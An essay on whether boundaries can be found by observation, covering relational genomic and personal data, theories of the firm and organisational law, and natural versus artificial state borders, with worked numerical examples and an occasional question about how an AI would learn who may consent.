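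Courts have found authorisation difficult to define too. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant in Georgia had used his own valid login to look up a licence plate for money, which his department's rules forbade. The US Supreme Court held that he had not broken the federal law against computer intrusion, because he was entitled to use that part of the database, whatever his reason. The majority compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but did not decide whether contracts and policies can close the gate or only technical barriers can.

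Passwords and permission lists would continue to keep people out even if everybody forgot who was supposed to have access to what. A learner could work out exactly what each account can open. But if a fired employee's name were still on a permission list, the learner would wrongly conclude that she was still authorized.

### One genome, many relatives

A message from Alice to a friend about a colleague's divorce concerns three people, and each of them might have a reason to keep it private. A group photograph may show where a dozen people were one evening. If one of them wants to post it and another objects, it isn't obvious whose data the photograph is.

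Genomes are an even harder case, because Alice didn't choose to share hers with her relatives and can't stop sharing it. On average, she shares about half of the DNA she inherited from recent ancestors with her sister, an eighth with a first cousin and less than 1% with a third cousin. Third cousins share a pair of great-great-grandparents, and many have never met.

Even that last overlap can be enough to identify someone. In 2018, police in the United States began uploading DNA from crime scenes to genealogy databases to look for a suspect's relatives. A match with a second or third cousin typically leaves tens or hundreds of candidates in the family tree, and investigators narrow these down by age, sex and location. Police in California found the serial killer Joseph DeAngelo this way.

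In *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches*, Erlich, Shor and colleagues (2018) studied how often this would work, using data from 1.28 million people who had taken consumer DNA tests. They projected that about 60% of searches for people of European descent would find a third cousin or closer relative. According to Science News' *Genealogy databases could reveal the identity of most Americans*, the results suggest that a database of about 3 million people could identify virtually any American of European descent. Erlich and colleagues also showed that the technique could identify participants in a public research project. Identifying someone through a cousin also requires family records and other details, but nearly all the people who could be identified this way would never have taken a test themselves.

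The largest databases have since grown far beyond 3 million people, though the biggest companies don't let police search their databases freely. In 2019, GEDmatch, a public genealogy site, began hiding its users from police searches unless they opted in. That gives Alice a choice about her own profile, but the police may still find her if her cousin opts in.

In 2023, intruders got into about 14,000 accounts at the genetic testing company 23andMe. The site showed customers information about their genetic relatives, so the intruders obtained data about some 6.9 million people. The company filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, when it had about 15 million customers. In July it sold its business, including the data, for $305 million to TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki. TTAM promised to keep to the existing privacy policies and to let customers delete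 their data, but customers can't delete the records of relatives who share some of their DNA.

### What Alice's brother gives away

Suppose some trait of Alice's and the same trait of her brother's have a correlation of 0.8, and that each is normally distributed with a variance of 1. If her brother discloses his, the best prediction of hers is 0.8 times his value, and the variance that remains is

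1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

So his disclosure leaves 36% of the variance in her trait unexplained. The typical error in guessing it falls to √0.36 = 60% of what it was. He has given away −½ log₂ 0.36 ≈ 0.74 bits of information about her.

Nothing crossed Alice's boundary when her brother did this. Critch's exfiltration counts only the information her inside adds to what the outside's present state already reveals, and that state includes her brother and everything he knows about himself. The information they have in common was already outside her, so even a perfect Markov blanket around Alice wouldn't keep it secret.

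Economists have often taken people's willingness to hand over their data for little or nothing as a sign that they don't value privacy much. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) offers another explanation: data from others like them has already given away most of their privacy. This is an externality, a harm to someone who isn't part of the deal.

In their model, a platform offers to buy data that helps it predict people's traits. The data is less precise than in the example above because it is the trait plus random noise with a variance of 1. Selling it removes half of the variance in the seller's own trait, and 0.8² / 2 = 0.32 of the variance in their sibling's. Suppose each unit of variance removed is worth 1 to the platform but harms the person it concerns by 2. Every sale then does more harm than good.

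Without the correlation, the market would lead to the right outcome. Alice wouldn't sell, because she would want at least 1 for data worth only 0.5 to the platform. The table shows what happens with a correlation of 0.8 if the platform pays each seller the least they would accept.

| Who sells | Variance removed, Alice | Variance removed, brother | Total paid | Platform's gain | Alice's gain | Brother's gain |
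|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only her brother | 0.32 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.18 | −0.64 | 0 |
| Both | 0.595 | 0.595 | 1.10 | 0.09 | −0.64 | −0.64 |

If Alice expects her brother to sell his data, she expects that sale to remove 0.32 of her variance whatever she does. Her own data would remove only about 0.275 more, so she will accept 0.55 for it instead of 1, and so will he for his. The platform makes a small profit, and both siblings end up worse off than if neither had sold, although neither could do better by refusing alone. With a correlation above about 0.85, the platform would pay less in total to buy from both siblings than to buy from only one.

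At a price of 0.55 each, it would also be stable for both siblings to refuse, since Alice wants 1 for her data if her brother isn't selling his. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the platform can bring about the outcome it prefers. That is doubtful for two siblings who can telephone each other, but more plausible for millions of strangers.

More generally, they show that this market is efficient if the data of everyone who values their privacy more than the platform values their data is uncorrelated with other people's data. Otherwise, the market may be so inefficient that closing it would make people better off overall. Competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem. They propose that an intermediary transform each person's data to remove its correlation with other people's data before the platform gets it. This would protect Alice from her brother's disclosures, but it could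 also remove information she wants others to have. If her brother's test shows an inherited heart condition, the correlation is the reason a doctor would check her too.

### Owning data, or governing it

Supporters of individual data ownership argue that companies would then have to ask people before using their data, and pay them for it. Courts also have long experience with theft and trespass. Ownership is attractive for a diary that only its author has read. But the siblings in the example each own their data and are free to refuse the platform's offer, and they still end up worse off.

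Joint ownership doesn't fix the proposal. If everyone a genome concerns had to consent before anyone used it, a third cousin could stop Alice from taking a medical test. If any one of them could consent on everyone's behalf, the cousin could sell what he knows about her.

Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information respects privacy if it fits the norms of its setting. The theory describes a flow by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. Alice's brother may tell his doctor that she has a heart condition, because doctors need to know about a patient's family and keep it confidential. If he tells her employer the same thing, he violates her privacy. This approach handles relational data much better than ownership does, because it doesn't require deciding whose fact it is.

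Norms can be bad, though, and sometimes none exist yet. In some places people have expected doctors to tell a man about his wife's illness before telling her. And when police first searched a genealogy website, people had no settled expectation about whether DNA that a cousin had uploaded as a hobby could make someone a suspect. Nissenbaum proposes judging norms by the purposes and values of the setting, such as health in medicine. But victims' families and genealogists may disagree about what a DNA database is for, and examining the DNA won't resolve that disagreement.

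In *Socializing Data Value* (2021), the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen objects that proposals to give individuals control over their data and proposals to pay them for it both "miss the point of data production in a digital economy", which is to relate people to one another as members of populations. A company may collect Alice's shopping history mainly because it helps to predict what thousands of people like her will do, and she can't consent on their behalf.

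*A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) develops this into an account of data as social relations that law and technology both create. Viljoen argues that individual rights over data cannot represent, let alone address, effects on whole populations. She does not treat collection as bad in itself. She wants to replace reliance on individual rights with more democratic institutions, which could stop uses of data that worsen inequality and support uses that benefit society. A town might vote to collect household water readings to find leaks in a drought, and forbid anyone to use them to set insurance premiums.

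A majority could also vote to collect data about an unpopular minority, and an individual right to refuse is most valuable to people who expect to lose such votes. Viljoen's approach could keep some individual rights as a safeguard, but then somebody has to decide when those rights override the vote. It is also unclear who should vote, because the people whom one genome concerns may live in five countries rather than one town. Under this theory, an AI would have to determine who belongs to the group that governs the data instead of who owns it, and it couldn't learn either by inspecting the data.

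### What differential privacy protects

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits how much the results of an analysis can depend on one person's record. Let D and D′ be two databases that are identical except for that record, and let M be a procedure that includes some randomness. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

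P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S).

The smaller ε is, the less difference the record can make.

A survey about drug use can achieve this with coins. Each person secretly tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A drug user then says "yes" with probability ¾ and anybody else with probability ¼. The ratio is 3, so ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1. A single "yes" is weak evidence that the person uses drugs, but the researchers can still estimate the share of users. If 40% of people say "yes" and p is the true share of users, then ¼ + ½p = 0.40, which gives p = 30%.

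Alice can therefore take part knowing that her answer will make little difference to what anyone can conclude about her. But differential privacy doesn't protect her from conclusions that others could draw just as well without her data. If a differentially private study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer who knows she smokes can raise her premium, even if she refused to take part. Likewise, if such a study found that a trait has a correlation of 0.8 between siblings, anyone who knew her brother's trait could estimate hers with 64% less variance.

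The guarantee also weakens when relatives are in the same database. For a group of five people, the factor e^ε becomes e^(5ε). With ε = 0.1, it rises from about 1.11 to about 1.65.

The definition looks like a good candidate for a natural boundary because it is exact and doesn't refer to anyone's customs. But someone has to choose ε, trading privacy against accuracy, and decide what counts as one person's record. The second decision is easy for the drug survey and much harder for a collection of group photographs.

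### Data that is personal for one holder and not for another

European law protects "personal data", information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether the same comments could be personal data for one organisation and not for another.

In 2017 the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, transferred a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, to a buyer. It later asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors for comments on whether they should get compensation. It received 23,822 comments from 2,855 participants and passed 1,104 of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte, replacing the names with random codes. Only the Board could connect a code to a person. Some participants complained that the Board had never told them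 Deloitte would see their comments.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the comments were personal data for the Board, because it could trace each one to its author. They might not be personal data for Deloitte, depending on whether it could undo the coding or identify the authors in other ways, such as by cross-checking the comments against other information. If the comments later went to a third party that could identify the authors, they would be personal data for that party.

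The Board still lost on the main point. The Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), explains that when the Board collected people's comments, it had to tell them who would receive those comments. The Board could identify the commenters at that point, so it didn't matter whether Deloitte could identify them later. The Court overturned the earlier judgment in the Board's favour and sent the case back to the lower court.

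In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, published draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* that follow this approach. In one example, a hospital sends excerpts from patient records to an independent research institute. Whether the excerpts are personal data for the institute depends on whether the institute could identify the patients. In another, a shop sends customer records to an agency that analyses them on the shop's behalf. If the shop can identify the customers, the records are personal data for the agency too. The agency and the institute might be equally unable to name anyone, but the cases differ because the institute decides what happens to the data it receives, while the shop decides for the agency.

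European politicians are still arguing about the definition of personal data. In February 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS (2026), which supervises the EU's own institutions, opposed a European Commission proposal to change it. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the member states agreed in October to keep the definition and add an article explaining when coded data is personal. But The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) reports that their text narrows the definition and would regularly exclude things like user IDs and IP addresses. The European Parliament had not yet adopted a position.

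None of this fits the idea that any careful observer could find a boundary around a piece of information. To find it, a learner with a perfect copy of the comments would also need to know who had the list of codes, who was working for whom and what else each of them could look up. Destroying the list would make the people who wrote the comments safer, whereas losing the deeds to a field destroys the evidence of where its boundary was.

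Under the test used by the Court of Justice of the European Union, a holder that is better at cross-checking has more personal data and therefore more duties, whereas a duty to respect people only while they are opaque would weaken as an AI became more capable. However, the Court also counts a means of identification as unlikely if the law prohibits it, or if it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. Hardly any identification would take a very capable AI disproportionate effort, so much of the protection would come from the law prohibiting it from identifying authors even when it could.

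## Firms

European courts have to ask what Deloitte could find out about the people who wrote coded comments before deciding whether those comments are personal data for Deloitte. But Deloitte is a worldwide network of legally separate firms that share a name, so answering that question first requires knowing which people and files count as Deloitte's.

A firm has no clear physical boundary: its employees go home in the evening, it may rent its building, and a supplier's staff may work at the next desk. An observer who couldn't read charters or contracts might still look for a firm's boundary by studying who takes orders from whom, or who controls which machines. Economists have built theories of the firm on both. Lawyers tend to draw the boundary by asking whose debts the firm's assets secure, which is much harder to observe.

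### Orders instead of prices

Inside a firm, orders replace the prices that coordinate activity between firms. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, treated this as the distinguishing mark of a firm. For example, workers may move to another town because wages rise there, but a worker who moves between departments of a factory usually does so because somebody told him to.

Coase argued that people form firms because buying every service on the market has costs. They have to find out the prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. An employee instead makes a single contract, agreeing to follow instructions within certain limits. This suits an employer who knows that she will need help next month but not what kind.

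A firm's growth is limited because each additional activity tends to cost more to manage than the last, and managers with too much to oversee make mistakes. A firm therefore tends to expand until organising one more transaction internally would cost as much as using the market or leaving it to another firm.

Suppose a bakery could do any of ten jobs itself, such as milling, delivery and cleaning. Managing one of them costs £1 a week, a second adds £2, a third adds £3, and so on. Buying in any one job costs £5.50 a week in searching and haggling, so the bakery will do five itself. If a new sales tax then adds £2 to each purchase, it will do seven, and its boundary will have moved even though its ovens and flour are the same. Coase noted that a sales tax would have this effect because it applies to market transactions but not to the same transactions inside a firm.

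A learner that knew these costs could predict how many jobs the bakery does, but not which ones. Coase was arguing against the economist Frank Knight, who thought the relation between a firm's efficiency and its size was "largely a matter of personality and historical accident". In this example, whether the bakery mills its own flour or delivers its own bread could still depend on accident.

An observer can at least watch for orders. But Coase also mentions Lancashire cotton weavers who could rent power and workshop space and get looms and yarn on credit. A visitor could easily have mistaken a room of these weavers for employees.

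### The power plant and the coal mine

Later economists put more weight on who owns the equipment. Oliver Williamson emphasised asset specificity, which is how much value an asset would lose outside a particular relationship. A delivery van has little specificity because any shop could use it. Hart (2018) uses the example of a power plant that depends on a neighbouring coal mine. A plant built there to burn that mine's coal would be worth much less without the mine.

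Once a plant that depends on a single mine is running, the mine's owner can threaten to stop supplying it unless the price goes up. Economists call this hold-up. A long contract helps, but no contract can cover everything that might happen in thirty years. Williamson therefore expected firms to bring such dealings in-house.

In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart explain that a firm gains residual rights over an asset when it buys the asset instead of contracting for its use. A contract can give the firm specific rights, such as the right to 1,000 tonnes of coal a week from a mine. The asset's owner holds the residual rights, which cover everything the contract leaves out.

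Suppose the plant could spend 6 refitting its boilers for a particular grade of the mine's coal, which would create a surplus of 10. The contract doesn't mention that grade, so the two sides would have to bargain over it after the refit. If neither can get any of the surplus without the other and they split it evenly, the plant gets 5 and loses 1 overall. Its owners foresee this and don't refit the boilers, even though the refit would produce a net gain of 4.

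Now suppose the plant owns the mine. The mine's manager knows the seams well, but if she refuses to cooperate, the plant can dismiss her, keep the mine and still obtain 6 of the 10. They bargain only over the other 4, so the plant gets 6 + 2 = 8, and the refit is worth its cost. Ownership raises the plant's disagreement point from 0 to 6. VoxEU, an economics website, similarly describes the theory as saying that when a contract is incomplete, owning an asset changes what each side could get elsewhere, and so its bargaining power. This is the kind of protection Critch hoped boundaries would give people in a negotiation.

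The protection also gives the manager less reason to invest, because she loses the rights that the plant gains. Suppose she could spend 2 on improving the mine, which would create a separate surplus of 8. If she owns the mine, she gets half of this, or 4, so she makes the improvement. If the plant owns the mine and could obtain 6 of the 8 without her, she gets half of the remaining 2, or 1, which is less than she would spend.

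| Who owns the mine | Does the plant refit its boilers? | Does the manager improve the mine? | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager | No | Yes | 8 − 2 = 6 |
| The power plant | Yes | No | 10 − 6 = 4 |

With these numbers, the plant and the mine should stay separate. If the improvement created a surplus of only 5, and the plant could obtain 3 of it without her, both sides would invest as before. But the gain from separate ownership would then be only 3, so the plant should buy the mine.

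On this theory, a firm is the set of assets under common ownership, and Hart explains that whether two firms should merge depends on which allocation of the residual rights is most efficient. To predict the boundary, a learner would need to know what each side would have invested under the arrangement they didn't choose. That is hard to observe, since looking at an old boiler doesn't reveal whether someone would have refitted it under different ownership.

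*Assets, Attributes, and Ownership* makes a different objection, that the theory implicitly assumes owners can enforce their residual rights perfectly. In practice an asset has many attributes, and other people can capture some of them when checking is expensive. Miners might dig the easiest seam first, or borrow the company's lorries at weekends. An observer who watched how people used the mine would notice this, but might misjudge who owned it.

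### What a company adds

Alice could run a bakery in her own name or set up a company to own it. She might give the same orders and use the same ovens either way, but her creditors would have different rights.

*The Essential Role of Organizational Law* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 2000) describes a firm as the common party to many contracts with workers, suppliers and customers. To fill this role, a firm needs people with the authority to commit it and assets that its creditors can claim if it breaks its promises. A person trading alone has both. A company also has assets that its own creditors can claim before its owners' personal creditors can, an arrangement Hansmann and Kraakman call affirmative asset partitioning. Limited liability does the reverse, protecting the owners' personal assets from the company's creditors. It is better known, but Hansmann and Kraakman think it is much less important.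 *Organizational Law As Commitment Device* (Ricks, 2016) calls asset partitioning the dominant view among business law scholars.

Suppose the bakery's ovens and stock are worth 100 and it owes its suppliers 80. Alice also has savings of 20 and personal debts of 120. If she owns the bakery in her own name and can't pay, all her creditors share assets of 120 against debts of 200. Each gets 60% of what she owes them, so the suppliers get 48 and her personal creditors get 72. If a company owns the bakery, the suppliers get their full 80. The other 20 goes to Alice as the shareholder, which together with her savings leaves 40 for her personal creditors.

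Leaving aside mortgages and similar securities, Alice would find it very hard to arrange this by contract. She could promise the suppliers first claim on the bakery, but her personal creditors already have a claim on everything she owns. She would have to persuade each of them, and everyone who later lent her money, to accept a place behind the suppliers. The contracts would also have to define a stock of flour, equipment and unpaid bills that changed every day.

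Even then, the suppliers couldn't easily check that she had kept her promise. She would be most tempted to break it when the bakery was failing, because she would need new loans and lenders would want a claim equal to the suppliers'. If the bakery had a hundred owners, each would have to get agreements from all of their own creditors, and each would bear only part of the harm from not getting them.

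Organisational law makes this much easier. The company's assets are whatever it holds title to, and its creditors are the people who made contracts in its name. The owners' personal creditors rank behind them, whether or not they agreed to. Because this rule binds people who were not party to the deal, Hansmann and Kraakman consider organisational law more important as property law than as contract law.

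A shareholder's personal creditors also can't normally force the company to sell its ovens. They can take her shares, but shareholders generally need a majority to break up the company. In some partnerships, a bankrupt partner's creditors can force a sale. They could threaten to do so to demand more than the sale would bring them, because breaking up a working business may destroy much of its value.

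The same rules can make a legal entity of something few people would call a firm. Hansmann and Kraakman counted marriage as a legal entity in Wisconsin and Arizona, where creditors of the marriage had priority in the couple's shared assets. They suggested calling it an "anti-entity" in California, where a creditor of one spouse could pursue all the marital property. A learner could observe solvent couples in Arizona and California for years without noticing this difference.

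### One business, several companies

Hansmann and Kraakman imagine a business that runs hotels and oil fields. It could be one company with two divisions, or a parent company that owns a hotel company and an oil company. The same board controls everything in both cases. But if the oil business collapses, the hotels' linen supplier could lose the money it is owed by the single company, whereas a separate hotel company will probably still pay it.

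An observer might get a hint about whether hotels are separately incorporated from the linen supplier's terms. Hansmann and Kraakman expect suppliers to give separately incorporated hotels better credit, because the suppliers then don't have to monitor the oil industry. But the terms would be a very weak clue to the full structure of a large group. Ten hotels can be divided among companies in 115,975 ways, from one company that owns them all to ten that own one each. If all of these were equally likely, an observer would need log₂ 115,975 ≈ 16.8 bits to identify the actual one.

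The register doesn't always settle where a firm's boundary lies either. If the hotel company is close to failing, the parent may be tempted to drain its assets and leave its creditors with nothing. Courts have several ways to deal with this, including "piercing the veil" between a company and its owner.

A franchise chain looks like one firm but contains many. A local company may own a burger restaurant and employ its cooks, while the brand's owner sets the recipes, uniforms and layout. A learner that grouped restaurants by how they looked and operated would treat the whole chain as one firm, as many customers do.

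Disputes over who employs the staff can be even harder. In 2015 the US National Labor Relations Board considered a California recycling plant where an agency supplied the workers who sorted the waste. It held that the plant's operator could be their joint employer because of control the operator exercised indirectly or had only reserved in its contract with the agency. In 2020 the Board adopted a rule that required substantial direct and immediate control. It tried to restore a broader test in 2023, but a federal court struck that down before it took effect. A change in the rule could move the sorters in or out of the operator's workforce without any change in their work.

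Reading the contracts can also be misleading. Uber argued in the British courts that its drivers ran their own businesses and that it was only their booking agent. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that they were Uber's workers, entitled to the minimum wage and paid holidays. The court looked at how the work was done, including the fact that Uber set the fares, rather than starting from the written agreements. Someone who watched the drivers work might therefore have judged their status better than someone who read only the contracts. But in 2020 California voters had approved a measure that treated such drivers as independent contractors if the companies met certain conditions.

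Uber's drivers are also a difficult case for the economic theories. They follow many of Uber's instructions, which puts them inside the firm on Coase's account. But Uber raises fares to attract drivers to busy areas, as a market would. The drivers also supply their own cars, which are outside the firm if a firm is the set of assets under common ownership.

### Following the goods

An observer could instead track shipments from plants. If companies own several stages of production to secure their supplies, a plant should send much of its output to other plants with the same owner.

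In *Vertical Integration and Input Flows*, Atalay, Hortaçsu and Syverson (2014) tested this with data on American goods-producing industries. They looked at firms that owned both upstream plants, which make a potential input, and downstream plants, which could use it. About half of the upstream plants reported no shipments to downstream plants in the same firm.

A learner that inferred ownership from deliveries would therefore make two kinds of mistakes. It might treat an independent parts maker as a division of the car company that buys nearly all its parts, and it might treat two plants with the same owner as separate firms.

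Atalay and colleagues suggest that common ownership mainly helps firms move intangible inputs between plants. These could include managers' knowledge of how to run a production line. If so, a learner might identify firms more accurately by tracking managers and their messages than by tracking shipments of goods. It would still have to distinguish a parent company from a consultant or franchisor, who also teach other businesses how to operate.

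Ownership does have some effect on shipments. *How Wide Is the Firm Border?* compares how far tens of thousands of establishments are willing to ship to recipients inside and outside their own firm. It estimates that having one more downstream establishment of the same firm in a place increases shipments there as much as a 40% reduction in distance would. A learner with enough records could detect this preference across the economy, but it couldn't reliably tell who owned a particular warehouse.

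### Who can say yes

Suppose an AI wants permission to change a hotel's booking system. It could watch the staff and learn that the receptionist takes orders from the manager, who takes orders from a regional office. The contracts don't follow this chain of command, because each employee usually has a contract with the company and not with her immediate boss. If the manager leaves, the company still owes the receptionist her wages. Hansmann and Kraakman note that economic theory doesn't fully explain why contracts are arranged this way.

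The hotel's manager can probably approve a new booking system, but he may have no power to sell the building. To sell it, the AI would need consent from the company's board or someone the board had authorised. An investor with 30% of the shares might have a larger stake in the hotel than anyone who worked there, but she couldn't consent for the company on her own. The AI would have to learn who had authority for each kind of decision, and some decisions might not come up for years.

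A learner could find out a good deal about a firm without using its records or anyone's beliefs about who works for whom. Forty restaurant workers who take orders from the same office, talk mostly to one another and share a kitchen form a cluster that any learner would find useful for predicting what they will do. If they all forgot whom they worked for and the records vanished, their skills and the layout of the building would remain, so a similar cluster might well form again.

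They couldn't tell from the kitchen that the hotel had belonged to a separate company, whether that company or its manager owed the linen supplier, or who had been entitled to sign for the company. These facts could matter a great deal if an AI protected only the cluster it could see. If one hotel in a group was failing, the AI might move money to it from a profitable one, thinking both were part of the same firm. If they were separate companies, it could be taking that money from the profitable hotel's creditors.

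## State territory and borders

A hotel company may own buildings in ten countries, and nothing about the buildings shows that they belong together. A state's territory, by contrast, is usually one continuous area, and its border often follows a river or a mountain range. If terrain determines these borders, a learner could find many of them by studying it. People have believed for centuries that states have natural borders, and governments have sometimes fought wars to reach the ones they considered natural.

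### The limits of France

In January 1793, during a debate about annexing Belgium, the revolutionary leader Georges Danton said that nature had marked the limits of France at the ocean, the Rhine and the Alps. French armies took the west bank of the Rhine the following year, but France lost most of it in 1814.

The old French kingdom had no clear outline. The rights of different rulers overlapped along its edges, and these overlaps were often easier to describe in words than to draw.

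The Pyrenees look like a better case. In 1659 France and Spain agreed that the mountains that had divided Gaul from Spain in ancient times should divide the two kingdoms, but they still had to work out which mountains those were. The hardest part was the Cerdanya, a broad, high valley whose river drains south into Spain. A border along the watershed would have left the whole valley Spanish, but the negotiators gave France 33 of its villages. Spain kept Llívia by arguing that it was a town, not a village, and it is still a Spanish enclave in France. Peter Sahlins's history of the valley, reviewed on the history website Not Even Past, covers both these negotiations and how the people who lived there responded.

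A learner with a perfect relief map could guess that a border runs somewhere along the Pyrenees. But it would put part of the Cerdanya in the wrong country, and it couldn't infer from the terrain that Llívia is a Spanish exclave inside France.

### Rivers and ridges

George Curzon organised five boundary commissions as viceroy of India. In his Oxford lecture *Frontiers* (1907), he distinguished natural frontiers from artificial ones, which people create without relying on features of the earth's surface. He thought the sea was the most effective natural frontier, followed by deserts and mountains.

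Curzon was more doubtful about rivers as frontiers, because he thought history showed that "rivers connect rather than separate". The same people tend to settle on both banks, as Germans did on the upper Danube. The French soon found the Mekong impracticable as a frontier because so many of the peoples of Laos lived on both sides of it. Curzon accepted that a river is easy to recognise, to name in a treaty and to defend at its bridges and fords. In his view, states had nearly always used rivers as frontiers for military reasons.

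So a river can be highly visible and still do badly on the leakage test. In peacetime, villagers on opposite banks may trade, fish and marry with one another more than with anyone beyond the hills. A learner that put boundaries where contact drops off would often draw one along the edge of the valley rather than down the middle of the river.

Mountains are better barriers, but they rarely form a clear line. Curzon noted that the Himalayas north of Kashmir are nearly 200 miles across. He thought the best line through a range was its crest or watershed, but in the Himalayas and the Andes the two are often in different places. In 1881 Argentina and Chile agreed on a border along the highest crests that divide the waters. In Patagonia many of the highest peaks aren't on the watershed, so Argentina claimed the line of the peaks and Chile claimed the watershed. In 1902 the British king, as arbitrator,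 drew a line between the two claims.

Curzon also mentioned "so-called Natural Frontiers" that nations claim out of ambition, expediency or sentiment. He thought these did not deserve the name and had caused many wars. Danton's Rhine would be a good example.

### Measuring artificial borders

Economists have used "natural" in a different sense. Alesina, Easterly and Matuszeski (2006), in *Artificial States*, call a border artificial if the people who drew it didn't live in the areas it divides, as when colonial powers drew lines across Africa. A border can be natural in this sense even if it doesn't follow any feature of the landscape. Nobody can check who drew every section of every border, so the paper uses two indirect measures instead.

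One is straightness, on the assumption that officials with rulers draw straighter lines than neighbours do. They lay a grid over a country's land border, count the boxes that the border crosses, and repeat this with boxes of twelve different sizes. They then fit the equation

ln(number of boxes) = a − D · ln(size of box).

Halving the size of the boxes doubles the number needed to cover a straight line, which gives D = 1, and quadruples the number needed to cover a line so crooked that it fills the page, which gives D = 2. D is 1.0429 for France's border and 1.0245 for Sudan's before South Sudan separated from it. The largest boxes are 512 times as wide as the smallest, so these values imply that going from the coarsest grid to the finest adds about 31% to the measured length of France's border and 17% to Sudan's.

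The other measure is the share of a country's population that belongs to an ethnic group also present in a neighbouring country. To limit their own judgement, Alesina and colleagues mostly identified groups by their names in reference works. French speakers in Switzerland and France therefore count as one group split by a border, but the Flemish in Belgium and the Dutch count as separate groups.

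Countries with straighter borders and more people from split groups tended to have lower incomes per head in 2002. The link with split groups held in every check that Alesina and colleagues tried. The link with straightness was weaker and lost statistical significance once they controlled for continent, deserts or how long states had existed in an area.

They also point out that the United States and Canada share a very straight border and are not failed states. They suggest that this border did less harm because the two governments drew it before many people moved in, although Indigenous peoples already lived on both sides. So straightness is some evidence of who drew a line, but weak evidence of whether it suits the people near it.

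*The Long-Run Effects of the Scramble for Africa* (Michalopoulos and Papaioannou, 2016) compared African ethnic groups split by borders with other groups. The two sets of groups were similar in several respects, except that their homelands differed in land area and bodies of water. Political violence was more common, more severe and longer-lasting in the split homelands, and neighbouring countries often intervened there with troops. A 2013 draft of the paper used records of more than 43,000 conflict events between 1997 and 2010 and estimated that conflict was about 30% more intense where split groups lived.

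Governments have often redrawn borders to fit peoples, so a learner might look for the right borders by mapping peoples instead of rivers. Tamkin, in *Deep Dive*, describes a study by Müller-Crepon, Schvitz and Cederman which argues that nationalism has created pressure to redraw borders this way since the nineteenth century. But borders also change peoples. Houle and Conroy-Krutz argue that members of groups divided by borders in Africa should feel less attached to their ethnicity than members of undivided groups. If they are right, a map of today's peoples already reflects some effects of the borders that the learner would use it to judge.

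### How Africa got its borders

*Endogenous Colonial Borders* (Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet, 2024) examines all 107 borders between pairs of African countries or colonies. Rivers, lakes and their watersheds were a main feature of 63% of these borders. Straight lines of any kind were a main feature of 37%, and lines of latitude and longitude were a main feature of only 18%. The paper disputes Alesina and colleagues' claim that 80% of African borders follow lines of latitude and longitude, and the idea behind it, that Europeans divided a continent they knew nothing about.

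These percentages count borders, not kilometres. Straight lines are a main feature of 78% of desert borders and 24% of other borders. Desert borders also tend to be long, so straight lines probably make up a larger share of total border length than of the number of borders.

Paine and colleagues also found that older political frontiers, usually those of African states, directly affected 66 of the 107 borders. Deciding what counts as a direct effect takes some judgement, but they published over a hundred pages of notes to support their decisions. They explain the pattern as a coordination problem. The European powers wanted as much land as possible without fighting one another, and they would all have preferred many possible borders to a war. A lake or the edge of a kingdom gave them an obvious place to stop. The European powers also agreed that a treaty with a ruler gave them a claim to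 everything that ruler controlled, so each had a reason to find out how far the ruler's power extended.

The border between Nigeria and Niger shows how this worked. In 1890 France accepted that Britain would have whatever "fairly belongs" to the Sokoto Caliphate, a large Muslim state, and the two countries drew a straight line from the Niger River to Lake Chad. France later learned that some places south of the line had never been under Sokoto. One was Maradi, where a ruling family that had fled Sokoto's forces stayed independent. In 1904 they replaced the line with one that took account of particular towns and roads and passed through a point 15 kilometres south of Maradi.

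Even where a border follows a river, the reason may be political. In 1922 Britain and Belgium proposed a border that cut the region of Gisaka off from Rwanda to make room for a British railway. Rwanda's ruler, the Belgians and the Catholic Church campaigned successfully to move it east to the "natural frontier" of the Kagera River, but one of their main arguments was that the land up to the river had belonged to the Rwandan kingdom.

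This is consistent with the evidence that borders split many ethnic groups. Paine and colleagues expected the powers to divide peoples who had no central state, because no single ruler could sign for all of them. The powers considered moving a border that divided the Ewe, in what are now Ghana and Togo, but decided against it because the Ewe had no clear political frontiers. In *African Borders*, the African Economic History Network's summary of the research, Paine and colleagues also accept that the placement of some lines, such as the straight border between Kenya and Tanzania, may be as good as random.

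### What prediction leaves open

Paine and colleagues also divided Africa into about 10,000 cells, each roughly 55 kilometres across, and estimated how likely a cell was to contain part of an international border.

| Feature | Chance of a border without it | Chance of a border with it |
|---|---|---|
| One of the ten longest rivers | 14.2% | 31.3% |
| One of the ten largest lakes | 14.4% | 50.0% |
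| The frontier of a precolonial state | 14.2% | 23.8% |
| Only the interior of a precolonial state | 16.0% | 6.6% |

These differences are large, so a learner that ignored geography would be much worse at guessing where borders are. But a cell with a great lake in it has only about an even chance of containing a border, and a cell with a great river probably doesn't contain one.

Even after finding the right cell, the learner would also lack most of the information needed to locate the border. Suppose it knows that the border enters the cell somewhere along the western side, and wants to find the crossing to within 100 metres. If the 550 possible places are equally likely, it needs another log₂ 550 ≈ 9.1 bits. A river through the cell might supply most of these bits, but only if the learner knows that the border follows the river.

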